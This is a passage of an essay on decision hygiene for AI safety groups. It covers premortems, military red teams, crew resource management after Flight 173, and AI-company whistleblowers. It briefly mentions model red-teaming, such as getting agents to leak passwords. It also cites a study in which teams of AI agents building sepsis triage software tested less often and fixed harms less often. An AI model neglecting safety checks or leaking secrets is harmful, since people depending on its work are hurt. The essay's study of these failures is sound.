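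Savannah River has the longest record of use among these examples. The site tried its first premortem soon after Klein's article appeared, and EFCOG's data cover almost eight years. The Department of Energy requires risk management at its sites, so project teams there had to produce a list of risks, and a premortem was a quick way to start it. The practice may have lasted more because it helped meet this requirement than because people were enthusiastic about it. An AI safety organization could copy the arrangement by refusing to approve a project's budget until the team has submitted its list of risks and the resulting changes.

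People who think time is short may also object that the exercise considers only the dangers of acting. *The Power of Pre-mortems*, from Klein's company ShadowBox Training, describes a "double-barreled" version that weighs the risks of acting against those of not acting. For example, a team deciding whether to publish a safety method could first suppose that publication helped attackers, and then that the method went unpublished and companies released models without it.

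### What AI safety organizations have published

AI safety organizations very rarely publish premortems on their own plans, and there may be no full account of a team session. The closest equivalents are on Manifund, a website where projects raise money from donors, which asks applicants for the most likely causes and outcomes "if this project fails". Forethought answered that it might make mistakes in its research or in choosing what to study, such as missing crucial considerations or using the wrong frames. Evitable, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, answered that it might get little attention, or do harm by polarizing the debate or damaging the reputation of the AI safety community.

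These answers are candid for fundraising documents, but the question is still about what might go wrong, and the applicants are asking the readers for money. Applicants can also easily sidestep the question. Another Manifund applicant, whose paper had already been accepted, replied that "the project has so far been a success".

Stories about how AI could go wrong for the world are much more common, but a story in which AI systems escape human control does not explain why a particular nonprofit's evaluation went unused. A proposal by Marie Davidsen Buhl of Rethink Priorities, a research organization, contains both kinds of thinking. Buhl suggested a group that would prepare for events such as a war between the United States and China, or strong evidence that human-level AI was a year away. In a separate list of arguments against her proposal, she wrote that the best people to run the group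 might have better things to do, and that it might be hard to get time from the leaders whose support it needed. A premortem of the group would start from those arguments.

Organizations may well hold premortems privately, and they have a good reason not to publish them. Klein asks people for the reasons for failure that they would ordinarily be too polite to mention, and few would write that the director loses interest in projects after three months if they expected donors to read it. An organization could publish the changes it made to its plan without the reasons.

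## Red teams that attack an organization's own plans

A red team is a group whose job is to criticize an organization's plans, ideally made up of people who had no part in writing them. In a premortem, by contrast, the people who wrote a plan spend an afternoon criticizing it themselves. The US Army trained people for red-team work at a special school until 2021, and Israeli military intelligence set up a unit for it after the 1973 war. Critics in both armies gave warnings that later events supported, but their superiors did little in response.

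### The Army's red-team school

The Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies (UFMCS) at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, after the invasion of Iraq went wrong in ways planners had not foreseen. *Who Stress-Tests U.S. War Plans?* (Gerber, 2026) recounts that planners overestimated the Iraqi security forces and did not anticipate that purging members of Saddam Hussein's party could feed an insurgency. Coffee or Die Magazine reports that a Pentagon team studying the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan blamed groupthink and rigid preconceptions for the slow response to insurgents. General Peter Schoomaker, the Army's chief of staff, wanted red teams to help it "escape the gravitational pull of western military thought".

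Accounts date the school to 2004, 2005 or 2006, but the best evidence is for 2005. Richmeier, a local reporter, wrote in *Army pilot program graduates students* in May 2006 that the Army had established the school the previous year and that its first course had begun in January. The school's own *Red Team Handbook* (UFMCS) also gives 2005. The U.S. Army's *Red Team Education and Training* (2014) gives 2006, which fits the start of teaching. Gerber and Coffee or Die Magazine give 2004, perhaps counting from the planning stage.

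Eighteen people graduated from the first course, which lasted 18 weeks and had no lectures. By July 2009 there were 228 graduates, according to UFMCS's *Red Team Overview Brief* (2009), and the school had added courses of nine, six and two weeks. It taught self-awareness, resistance to groupthink, cultural empathy and critical thinking. Students examined their own reactions in a daily journal, on the theory that people who don't know their own biases will have trouble finding other people's.

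The handbook lists nearly fifty techniques, including the premortem. In another, called "four ways of seeing", planners write down how each side sees itself and how it sees the other. In *Maximize Your Returns* (2026), Lex Oren, an Army Reserve officer, illustrates it with the deception before the Normandy landings of 1944. The Allies invented an army opposite Calais, and this worked because they had judged correctly what German commanders would believe about Allied intentions. Nobody in 1944 used the school's technique, so the example doesn't show that teaching it helps.

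### Beside the planning staff

*Red Teaming*, a booklet the Army's Training and Doctrine Command published in about 2008, describes a plan for teams of three to five officers at the headquarters of divisions, corps and armies. Each team would work for the commander or the chief of staff. Its leader would hold about the same rank as the heads of the main staff sections, so that they could not easily dismiss the team's objections as coming from a junior officer. The team would not have to produce the staff's routine documents, which would leave it time to read and question them.

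Suppose a convoy's plan depends on local police guarding a bridge. The planners may never have written this down because it seemed obvious. A red team would list it as an assumption and ask what evidence supports it and what the convoy will do if the police leave. During a war game, it would also object if the staff gave the enemy a convenient motive or left out some of the enemy's weapons. UFMCS described the red team as an "in house skeptic" that should improve a plan as well as criticize it.

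This kind of red teaming differs from playing the enemy, which armies also call red teaming. Someone who plays the enemy attacks the plan on the map, and the plan may survive even if it rests on a false belief about the local police. Gerber distinguishes war games, which find faults in how a plan would be carried out, from red teams, which find faults in the ideas behind it.

Red teams entered joint doctrine, the guidance shared by all the US services, in May 2016. FAS's *Red Teams Needed to Critique Military Operations* quotes the new, nonbinding doctrine note, which advised commanders to keep red teams "organizationally, physically, and intellectually separate" from intelligence staff. The note said different people should approve the two groups' reports, even when both studied the same problem. A later joint planning manual also encouraged commanders to use red teams, but Oren finds that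 most red teams are still part of intelligence sections. The Army's planning manual mentions red teaming ten times in more than 400 pages.

TRADOC conceded that the value of a small team at a large headquarters was "difficult to quantify" and offered favourable comments from graduates and commanders instead. Such comments are weak evidence, since a commander who asked for a red team is likely to value one.

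### Warnings at Central Command

Gerber served on the red team at US Central Command, which plans operations in the Middle East, in 2012 and 2013. The command's plans then assumed that Afghan forces could keep the Taliban from power after the international mission ended, and that Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria would soon collapse. Her team argued that the Afghan forces might be unable to hold off the Taliban and that Assad might last longer than expected. The Taliban took Kabul in 2021, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024.

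The planners had acknowledged both possibilities. But they had no procedure for writing a contingency plan without an order, and no one required them to show decision-makers the alternatives. An extra scenario would also have complicated work that was already hard.

This is one team member's recollection, and the team had said only that things might go differently. Gerber does not list the team's mistaken challenges, though there were probably some. But by her account, the planners listened, agreed that the team might have a point, and went back to the plan they had orders to write, so ignorance or hostility probably doesn't explain their failure to act.

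### Why the Army closed the school

The Army closed the school in 2021 without naming a successor, explaining that it would "repurpose" the $2.5 million annual budget for other priorities. Coffee or Die Magazine placed the decision in the context of the Army's shift from fighting insurgencies to preparing for possible wars with Russia and China, which also led it to close its Asymmetric Warfare Group. Steven Bucci, a retired special forces officer, told the magazine that the move was shortsighted and compared it to the Army's decision after Vietnam that it would never fight insurgents again.

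The change of enemy explains only part of the decision. Cultural empathy may have seemed less urgent once soldiers stopped patrolling Iraqi towns, but a plan for war with China also rests on assumptions. The saving was also small. In the week of the magazine's report, the Pentagon awarded $20 million a year for university research on hypersonic weapons, eight times the school's budget. More generally, Gerber says red teaming declined because planners were short of time and resources and people disliked being challenged.

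In *On Red Team's Closure*, logos52, a former student who considers red teaming a core part of his professional identity, calls the decision to close the programme "100% justified". He argues that the tools needed long workshops and trained facilitators, which suited a permanent think tank better than busy leaders, and that in practice they often slowed decisions and made leaders hesitate. He would have kept about a fifth of the programme, reducing the self-awareness lessons to a 30-minute journaling exercise and replacing the long checklists with quick drills. He adds that AI can now produce dozens of critical perspectives in minutes, so the scarce skill is judging which of them matter.

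One graduate's opinion can't establish that the courses were too long, but he and Gerber agree that red teams took time that planners felt they didn't have. Gerber still wants the teams back. She argues that finding a bad assumption in the briefing room takes less time than finding it during a war. That is true when the assumption is bad, but the staff also has to spend time on challenges that reveal no problem.

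The two recent proposals for restoring red teams deal with this cost differently. Oren found 235 red-team positions in the Army's records in September 2024, three years after it had closed the school that trained people for them. He wants the Army to reopen the school and put trained red-team members in divisions, brigades and battalions, down to units of about 600 people. Existing staff would take on the role as an extra duty, so the Army wouldn't have to add posts, but units could easily drop the work in a busy month. Gerber would give every planner some training, starting with a module of perhaps two hours, and keep permanent teams only at commands that plan continuously for high-stakes operations. She would also have planners recheck their main assumptions every time they update a plan.

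Oren acknowledges that red teaming can lengthen planning. He also considers the objection that AI could do the work instead. He responds partly by citing a Marine Corps test in which ChatGPT gave good advice early in a war game but did not produce a coherent strategy. The test dates from 2023 or earlier, so it is poor evidence about 2026 models.

### Israel's devil's-advocate unit

Israel created its unit after Egypt and Syria attacked it by surprise in October 1973. The Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure, recommended that military intelligence set up a body to challenge its own assessments. The unit's informal name, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase from the Talmud that means roughly "the opposite seems true." William Colby, then head of the CIA, proposed something similar for the United States after the same war, but the proposal never led to a decision, according to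 Marchio's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after the Arab-Israeli War*.

Three former insiders wrote a history of the Israeli unit, which Kobi Michael reviewed in INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*. They describe a dilemma familiar to permanent critics. The unit is supposed to "shock, upset, shake, and destabilize", but this sours relations with the analysts it criticizes, and they may exclude it from their discussions. It then knows less, and the analysts can fairly complain that its criticism misses details. The three recommend more dialogue, and they find that the unit's effectiveness depends heavily on how much the chief of military intelligence trusts its head.

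By 2023 the unit consisted of one civilian and a small number of reservists, according to *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024). The prevailing view was that Hamas wanted quiet in Gaza. The unit's head argued in writing on September 21 and 26 that Hamas would soon start a confrontation. He repeated this in a speech on September 26 and to the chief of military intelligence on September 27. Hamas attacked ten days later and killed more than 1,200 people.

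The unit's head described these warnings in a December 2023 letter, written after the attack. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil's Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* summarizes a television report that quoted the letter. He wrote that his two papers had gone to all the decision-makers in the army and the government. He based his warnings on political developments. Israel was moving towards normal relations with Saudi Arabia, and the Palestinian Authority, a rival of Hamas, was showing signs of recovery. The published extracts warn of growing danger but contain no date and no forecast of a mass invasion, so a commander who believed him would not have known when to reinforce the border.

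Hanauer and Connell doubt that a larger unit would have persuaded anyone, because the leaders rejected everything that contradicted their view. The army's inquiries support this to some extent. In *There was no focal point on Oct. 7*, Lappin quotes an official's summary of them, which said there had been no deep discussion of the question "What if we are wrong?" Two papers, a speech and a presentation evidently did not prompt such a discussion. Israel National News reports that in November 2025 a committee of former senior officers said the army had gathered good intelligence before the attack and could have raised the alarm if it had analysed it properly.

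Sources disagree somewhat about how alone the unit's head was. The historian Uri Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people in military intelligence had warned of war in 1973 and their chief ignored them, whereas in 2023 most of the directorate was wrong. Hanauer and Connell emphasize that junior analysts and border sentries did warn their superiors in 2023, without effect. Both accounts could be right if the 2023 warnings came mainly from the bottom of the hierarchy.

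In the early hours of October 7, the army's chief of staff told military intelligence to go through its information again without assuming that Hamas wanted to avoid war. Hanauer and Connell call this the first known request of its kind from a senior leader about Gaza. The attack began about three hours after the chief of staff's first briefing.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

Experiments suggest that people assigned to criticize a plan can improve decisions, though less than people who sincerely disagree with it. In 1990 Charles Schwenk published a meta-analysis of two techniques. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks a plan and its assumptions without having to offer an alternative. In dialectical inquiry, someone builds a rival plan on opposite assumptions and the group hears both sides. President Eisenhower used competing teams in a somewhat similar way to review Cold War strategy.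 Schwenk found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than an expert's unchallenged recommendation, while the results for dialectical inquiry were less clear. Much of the research used students working on artificial problems, with no careers at stake and no one obliged to carry out the decision.

In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that included a person who sincerely held a minority view with groups in which they had asked someone to play devil's advocate. The groups with a sincere dissenter thought of more and better solutions, even when the other groups knew that their devil's advocate believed the position she was arguing. This suggests that the role itself weakened her argument, because listeners could tell themselves that she had to make it.

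The Israeli unit's head had the same difficulty. His job was to argue against the consensus, so his superiors could not easily tell a routine exercise from a real alarm. A history of the unit favors the name "red team" over "devil's advocate", but a new name would not remove the problem. It might help more to let the critic stay silent when a plan seemed sound, and to require him to say how likely his objections were to be correct. Subordinates who dissent without being asked are at least plainly sincere, although they take a greater personal risk.

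Even a good red team will often be wrong, but its objections can still save more time than they take to check. Imagine an organization that makes 100 plans, ten of which have a serious flaw. Its red team objects to eight of the flawed plans and 18 of the 90 sound ones, so only eight of its 26 objections, or 31 percent, are correct. A busy director might conclude that the red team is a nuisance. If checking an objection takes two working days and catching a flaw early saves 50, however, the organization spends 52 days on checking and saves 400, a net gain of 348 days. If the red team had to object to every plan, it would catch all ten flaws and save 500 days, but checking would take 200, reducing the net gain to 300. Most directors would also stop reading the objections long before the hundredth.

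These figures are invented because real ones are scarce. No field study seems to have compared how plans turned out with and without a red team, let alone assigned red teams at random. The closest evidence in these cases is a RAND analysis, cited by Hanauer and Connell, which found that US intelligence reports using structured techniques considered a wider range of outcomes than other reports. That is useful, but it does not mean that the reports were more accurate or that anyone acted on them.

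### Making criticism harder to ignore

The failures at Central Command and in Israel had different causes, which matters for anyone designing a red team.

| | US Central Command, 2013 | Israeli military intelligence, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Access | No requirement to show alternatives to decision-makers | Papers sent to senior decision-makers, and a presentation to the intelligence chief |
| Independence | In-house team | Separate unit, but with hardly any staff |
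| Timing | During planning, on assumptions already built into the plans | 10 to 16 days before the attack, after resources had moved away from Gaza |
| Duty to reply | None | None reported |

Access to the decision-maker would have helped most at Central Command, where the alternatives might not get past the planners. In Israel, the unit's head already had more access than most critics get. A critic therefore seems to need both access to the leader and the leader's trust.

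Independence means that the people whose plan is under review can't edit the report or decide the critic's promotion. Too much independence leaves the critic ignorant of the work, a risk noted in the Israeli unit's history. A sensible compromise is to give red-team members full access to the planners' documents and meetings but have them report to someone else. Rotating people through the role would also stop colleagues from treating one person as the office pessimist. The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel's October 7 Intelligence Failures* goes further and recommends training all analysts in these techniques instead of relying on lone contrarians. But a task assigned to everyone is easy to neglect, and the Israeli unit's historians insist that a culture of criticism needs an institution to support it.

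Criticism should also come before the organization commits to a plan. After a rocket barrage in 2021, Israel moved intelligence resources from Hamas's fighters to its rockets, leaving three people in the army's Gaza Division to study Hamas's ground forces. A red team could have challenged that decision at the time, when keeping a few more analysts would have required little. By late September 2023, the critic had to overturn a settled view with little fresh evidence, because hardly anyone was still collecting it.

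Both cases lacked a requirement to reply to the red team in writing. Gerber takes her model from a US intelligence directive that requires analysts to name their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and document why they set them aside. She would have planners do the same with a red team's findings. The director can still reject an objection, but she has to give a reason that others can check later, and having to write it down makes it harder to settle for a weak one. The reply can become a formality if "we have considered this point" is enough, so it is better to require the director to state what observation would change her mind and set a date to review it.

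### Red teams in AI safety

In AI, "red-teaming" usually means attacking a model to find its flaws, for example by trying to get a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon or an agent to leak a password. This work is valuable, but it tests how the model behaves. It would not reveal that a company's whole safety plan depends on a false assumption, or that nobody will use a nonprofit's research. An organization can therefore employ a large red team and have no one whose job is to question its strategy. Gerber describes a similar problem in the armed forces, where many commands kept the teams that imitate the enemy but dropped those that examined the commands' own reasoning.

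The largest public attempt at the other kind of red-teaming was a contest that the Effective Altruism Forum ran in 2022. The forum is a website for people who try to do as much good as possible with their money and careers, including many who work on AI safety. The organizers invited criticism of effective altruism's ideas and institutions, received 341 entries and awarded $120,000 to 31 of them. The top prizewinners included a critique of the cost-effectiveness model used by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, and a review of a model that the funder Open Philanthropy had used to forecast when transformative AI would arrive.

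It is hard to say how much changed as a result, since a prize shows only that judges admired an essay. At least one target wanted more criticism. GiveWell ran its own contest that autumn, asking for criticism that could alter which programmes it funded. About six weeks after the forum announced its winners, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of the movement's largest donors, and his collapse did more damage than any of the modelling errors in the winning entries. Essayists working from public documents can check a published spreadsheet but not a donor's accounts. A red team with inside access could at least have asked what would happen if the money stopped.

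In 2023, Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, paid outsiders to attack its assumptions. It offered $225,000 for essays on when human-level AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe, two judgments on which much of its AI spending depended. One of the two first prizes went to an essay arguing that financial markets did not expect transformative AI within decades. Challenging assumptions about timing is useful for a group whose staff all believe that time is short. The critics were independent, and the organization reading their essays had power over grants. However, the contest was not tied to a particular decision, and a funder can award a prize without having to say which grants it will change.

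A smaller organization could meet all four conditions without a contest. Suppose a research group of 12 is about to choose a two-year agenda. Before the director approves any hiring, two colleagues who will not work on the agenda and one paid outsider spend a week reading the plan and the evidence for it. They write up to five objections, each with the probability that it is correct. The director then takes half a week to answer them in writing, and the whole group sees both documents. This takes three and a half of the group's roughly 1,150 person-weeks over the two years, or 0.3 percent, and delays hiring by about two weeks. A language model could draft more objections for the three to review, but one of them should have to sign any that they pass on.

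The arrangement still has to last into its second year, when the group is busy and the outsider's contract has ended. Gerber suggests using forecasts to decide when to revisit an assumption. If the agenda depends on companies giving researchers access to their newest models, the group could estimate each quarter how likely this is to continue, and recall the red team if the estimate drops below 70 percent. Updating one number takes minutes, so the group is more likely to do this than a full review in the week of a deadline.

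## Speaking up in the cockpit and in other hierarchies

On December 28, 1978, United Airlines Flight 173 ran out of fuel near Portland, Oregon, while its captain was dealing with a fault in the landing gear. The first officer and the flight engineer had both mentioned the fuel, but neither told him plainly that he had to land. Ten of the 189 people on board died, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's summary, *United Airlines, Inc., McDonnell-Douglas, DC-8-61, N8082U*. The crash helped bring about crew resource management, which trains crews to share information, question superiors and divide work under pressure. A first officer may have only minutes to object and has to contradict the person in charge, unlike members of a red team, who have days or weeks to object to a plan and whose job is to do so.

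### The last hour of Flight 173

According to the accident report reprinted in AVweb's *Close-Up*, the crew heard a loud thump when they lowered the landing gear, and the lights that confirm the main wheels are down did not come on. At 17:12 they told air traffic control about the problem and began circling at 5,000 feet with about 13,300 pounds of fuel. The engines burned roughly 220 pounds a minute, so the fuel would last about an hour.

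They checked the gear, which seemed to be down, and consulted the airline's maintenance staff. The captain then waited for the flight attendants to prepare the passengers for a rough landing. He set no time limit, although the flight manual called for one, and he assured the airline he would not hurry the attendants.

At 17:49 the first officer asked how much fuel was left, and the captain read 5,000 pounds from the gauge. That was enough for about 23 minutes, but nobody worked this out aloud. A minute later the captain asked for a landing weight that assumed another 15 minutes in the air, and the flight engineer replied that this would "really run us low on fuel here." This was the clearest warning anyone gave before the first engine failed. At 18:02, when the aircraft was five miles from the airport and flying away from it, the engineer said they had "about three on the fuel and that's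 it", meaning 3,000 pounds. The captain responded with an instruction about the fuel pumps on touchdown.

At 18:06 the first officer told the captain they were about to lose an engine. The captain asked why, twice, and the first officer answered, "Fuel." The last engines stopped about seven minutes later. The aircraft came down in a suburb six nautical miles from the airport, about two minutes' flight at its holding speed.

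The NTSB mainly blamed the captain for failing to monitor the fuel and respond to what his crew told him. It added that the other two crew members had either not fully grasped the danger or not got their concern across, without settling which. As far as the NTSB could tell, nobody had the job of dividing the remaining fuel by the burn rate. Giving someone that job might have saved the flight if the two didn't understand the danger, whereas assertiveness training would not have. If they did understand it, they needed to speak more plainly.

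The crew had formal permission to speak up, since United's operations manual told them to advise the captain immediately if they noticed a departure from safe practice. The captain was not in a rush, but his attention had narrowed to the landing gear, much as a research group's attention can narrow to its next deadline.

### From the accident report to airline training

In June 1979 the NTSB recommended that airlines teach captains "participative management" and the rest of the crew assertiveness. At a NASA workshop the same year, researchers traced the human errors behind most air crashes to failures of communication, decision-making and leadership. *The Evolution of Crew Resource Management Training in Commercial Aviation* (Helmreich, Merritt and Wilhelm, 1999) describes the courses that followed. United started the first comprehensive US programme in 1981, modelling it on a course for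 corporate managers. Pilots diagnosed their own management styles, and at some airlines they played games such as "Lost on the Moon", in which they ranked supplies by their value for survival. Some pilots dismissed the courses as "charm school".

Later courses moved closer to the work of flying. In 1990 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, began giving airlines more freedom over their training if they taught crew resource management to every flight crew and had crews practise it in full simulated flights. By the late 1990s, Helmreich and his co-authors wanted airlines to present the training as error management, in which crews try to avoid errors, catch those they make before they take effect, and limit the damage from the rest. The researchers thought many pilots had lost sight of this purpose. When interviewers asked crews what the training was for, a typical answer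 was that it helped them work together better.

### What crews learn

A crew starts with a briefing, in which the captain explains the plan, names the likely difficulties and asks the others to speak up if something looks wrong. A briefing on Flight 173 could have set the latest time for starting the approach. In cross-checking, a second person verifies an important action. For example, if one pilot types a new route into the flight computer, the other reads it before the aircraft follows it. Crews also divide tasks when something breaks. One person flies, another works on the fault, and somebody has to keep watching everything else.

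Graded assertion is a way of objecting that starts mildly and becomes firmer if the person in charge doesn't respond. The speaker states the concern, proposes an action, challenges the superior directly and, as a last resort, takes over.

In an invented version of Flight 173, it is 17:50 and the first officer says, "I'm worried about the fuel. We have 5,000 pounds, which is about 23 minutes." The captain replies that the cabin crew need another 15 minutes. "Then let's turn towards the airport now, and they can finish on the approach," the first officer says. The captain wants to check the gear lights once more. "Captain, if we keep circling, we will run out before we reach the runway," the first officer says. "We have to turn now." The captain is looking at a circuit breaker and doesn't answer. The first officer says, "I'm taking us in," turns the aircraft and tells Portland they are coming.

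The exchange takes less than a minute and leaves about 22 minutes of fuel for a flight of about 18 miles. It might well have ended at the second step, because the real captain later told investigators that the cabin crew could have finished during the final approach.

With these steps, a junior person doesn't have to choose at the outset between silence and confrontation. The captain can also recognize a direct challenge as part of the procedure, not as insubordination. But the speaker has to keep escalating. The real crew mentioned fuel several times in 20 minutes, and almost every time they only asked for a number or read one out.

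### Whether the training works

Accident rates cannot show whether the training works, because accidents are too rare and courses differ too much. Suppose an airline makes half a million flights a year and, without training, has an average of one fatal accident per million flights. It can expect five fatal accidents in a decade, or 2.5 if training halves the risk. But even without training, it would have two or fewer by chance in about one decade in eight.

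Researchers therefore measure what crews think and do. Helmreich and colleagues gave most weight to reports from observers on ordinary flights, because a crew that cooperates well in front of an examiner may not do so on a normal flight. The observers saw better teamwork after training that included simulator practice and regular refreshers.

Eduardo Salas and colleagues were more cautious in *Does crew resource management training work?* (2006). They reviewed 28 published evaluations from aviation, medicine, shipping, nuclear power and offshore oil. Trainees generally liked the courses, but the effects on learning and behaviour were mixed, and the reviewers could not tell whether safety had improved. In a 2008 meta-analysis, Paul O'Connor and colleagues combined 16 evaluations and found large effects on attitudes and behaviour, and a medium effect on knowledge. The two results differ partly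 because a meta-analysis can include only studies that report usable numbers, and it can report a large average even when some courses achieve little. Hardly anyone has since done the more rigorous evaluations that Salas and his co-authors called for, according to Pollitt, Vlaskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Whither CRM?*

Surgical deaths are common enough for researchers to count. The US Department of Veterans Affairs adapted the airline training for its hospitals. Each hospital prepared for two months, then held a day of teaching in which surgical teams learned to challenge one another over safety risks and to hold briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards (Medical Xpress, 2010). Coaches then interviewed each hospital's team every quarter for a year.

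*Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality* (Neily, Mills and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2010) compared hospitals that had done medical team training with hospitals still waiting for it. It covered 182,409 procedures at 108 hospitals, according to Cardiovascular Business. Annual surgical deaths fell by 18 percent at the 74 trained hospitals and by 7 percent at the other 34, according to AHRQ PSNet.

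The department did not choose at random which hospitals went first, and Paddock notes that those most in need of training may have done so. This is a serious concern because the trained hospitals started at 17 deaths per 1,000 procedures and the others at 15, and both groups ended at 14. Some of the larger fall could therefore be a return to the average that would have happened without the training. But Neily and colleagues found that each further quarter of the programme was associated with about half a death fewer per 1,000 procedures, which is some evidence of a real effect. The study is still the best evidence that this kind of training saves lives, but it covers only hospitals, where the teams also had new checklists to work through.

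Airline training has lasted for more than 40 years, longer than all but a few other decision-hygiene routines, probably mainly because regulators made it compulsory for flight and cabin crew. But when Helmreich and his co-authors surveyed pilots several years after their first course, acceptance of its basic ideas had slipped, even among pilots who had taken refreshers. They suspected that managers and examiners were not supporting the training. A small group of pilots at every airline rejected the ideas from the start, and remedial training did little to change their views.

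Pollitt and colleagues, who include working airline captains, describe a similar decline in the courses. Industry critics complain that many have become a "checkbox" exercise, with recycled slides or solitary e-learning in place of group practice. Regulators tend to add topics after accidents without reorganizing the syllabus, so instructors have more to cover. An organization that copies the airlines should therefore copy the simulator sessions and the observers on ordinary flights as well as the annual class.

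### Why people stay silent

Nadine Bienefeld and Gudela Grote asked 1,751 cockpit and cabin crew at a European airline about times when they had felt they should speak up. In their 2012 paper, they reported that crew members had stayed silent in about half of these episodes. First officers and pursers, who lead the cabin crew, stayed silent most often. The main reasons were fear of damaging relationships, fear of punishment, and operational pressure. People may misremember such episodes, and the survey covered only one airline, but the industry had been teaching crews to speak up for three decades.

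The third reason matters most under sustained urgency. Someone who would gladly raise a doubt in a quiet month may decide that the team is too busy to be interrupted this week. If every week is like that, they never raise it, even though nobody on the team is afraid to speak up.

Research on psychological safety examines the fear of speaking up. Psychological safety is a shared belief that team members can ask questions, admit mistakes and disagree without being humiliated or punished. Amy Edmondson, who studies organizations at Harvard, came to the idea after finding that better-led hospital units reported more medication errors, probably because their nurses were more willing to do so. In her 1999 study of 51 teams at a manufacturing company, teams with more psychological safety also did more to learn from their work, for example by asking for feedback and discussing errors.

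Most of this evidence is correlational, and a team may feel safe because it is doing well. In 2023 Liat Eldor, Michal Hodor and Peter Cappelli reported that very high levels of psychological safety could harm performance on routine tasks, but less so when team members held one another accountable. People who feel safe may also still have nothing useful to say. The accident report on Flight 173 does not record the captain rebuking anyone for mentioning fuel, and he answered most of the questions politely while he continued circling.

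### Employees who object at AI companies

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of leading AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six signed anonymously. They asked companies not to enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent body, and to support open criticism by staff. They also asked companies not to retaliate against people who go public after other routes have failed. This last request resembles graded assertion, in that people go public only after trying earlier steps. OpenAI had recently released most former staff from exit agreements that barred them from criticizing the company. It responded to the letter by saying that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee.

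A California statute that took effect in January 2026 requires large AI developers to give employees who work on serious risks an anonymous internal channel for reporting catastrophic dangers, and to send those who use it monthly updates on the company's response. The update requirement is valuable because it obliges the company to reply, whereas no one was obliged to reply to either of the military red teams.

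How often people use a reporting channel for small problems is a good sign of whether they trust it. American Airlines, working with the pilots' union and the FAA, set up a confidential system that let pilots report safety concerns, including their own errors, without risking punishment. According to Helmreich and his colleagues, it received nearly 6,000 reports in two years. If an AI company's channel receives only two reports a year, both about disasters, its staff get little practice in using it.

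In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after three years researching model training there and at OpenAI. His public post, quoted in *An Anthropic Researcher Quit Over AI Extinction Risk* (Hopkins, 2026), accused both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". According to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. As at US Central Command, even open agreement from a senior colleague does not by itself change what an organization does.

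David Robinson left OpenAI the following month. He had led the writing of the safety reports for 12 launches, and he argued in an essay in The Atlantic that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough", according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), he objected to OpenAI's approach of releasing products, looking for problems and then improving its safeguards. He said this "guarantees periodic failures", which become larger as the systems become more capable. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices.

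When someone resigns in protest, the lower steps may have failed, may never have existed, or may have worked as intended, with managers listening to the objection, answering it and deciding against it. Telling these cases apart requires knowing what the person proposed beforehand, to whom, and what reply they got, and neither public account settles this.

The two complaints suggest that an employee whose concern isn't about a broken rule may have few options between raising it with a manager and leaving. Hotlines work best for a specific breach, such as a skipped test. Coxon objected to the race itself and Robinson to the company's culture, and neither is a breach of any rule. Robinson's job let him describe the risks of each new model, but a report on one launch is an awkward place to argue that launches come too often.

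Resignation is also a poor substitute for taking control, the last step in the cockpit. A first officer who takes over lands the aircraft, whereas a researcher who resigns leaves the project running with one fewer person to object. A right to veto a training run is a closer equivalent, and some companies could include one in their rules for pausing. Resigning can still alert outsiders to the dispute, which staying cannot do. It also shows that the dissenter is sincere, which is hard for an assigned critic to prove.

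### One person to watch the fuel

Teams of AI agents can fail in the same way as the crew of Flight 173. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) had Claude models build software that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a deadly reaction to infection. The agents had to balance the number of cases caught against cost. Teams of nine agents tested the finished system less often than a single agent did, and were less likely to fix a harm when they found one. With the model Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for a single agent. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help. Naming one agent as safety lead often helped, and it worked most reliably when a coordinator also wrote down the safety requirements for everyone.

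A human team can name such a person too. Suppose a 12-person research group holds a ten-minute briefing every Monday. The lead states the plan and what would change it, then names someone to watch one quantity the others are likely to neglect, such as the safety tests still to run before a launch. That person reports it in terms of time, for example, "At this rate we finish testing nine days after the launch." The briefing takes two of the group's roughly 480 person-hours a week, or 0.4 percent.

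The group also needs ways to escalate beyond that remark. If the lead hasn't answered within two working days, the objection goes to the director in writing, and the director has a week to reply. Any two members could also have the right to delay an irreversible decision for 48 hours. This is weaker than taking over, but a director is more likely to grant it. If members used it on four decisions a year, each decision would take two days longer, and most of the group could keep working in the meantime.

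By the second year, people may well be reciting the Monday briefing by rote. The airlines' experience suggests rehearsing an objection at least once a year, with the director playing the captain who doesn't answer, and having someone from another team sit in on an ordinary meeting. The visitor can count how often junior members disagree and note what happens next. If none of them disagrees over several meetings in a group that is always in a hurry, the director should ask people privately what they have been leaving out.

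## After-action reviews

An after-action review is a structured discussion, soon after an event, of what people intended, what happened, why, and what to change. The US Army made these reviews routine at its National Training Center in California, where units hold one after each battle against a mock enemy. Junior soldiers find it easier to speak up there than a first officer does in a cockpit, because the battle is over, the casualties were simulated, and someone from outside the unit asks them what they saw.

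### Reviewing a mock battle

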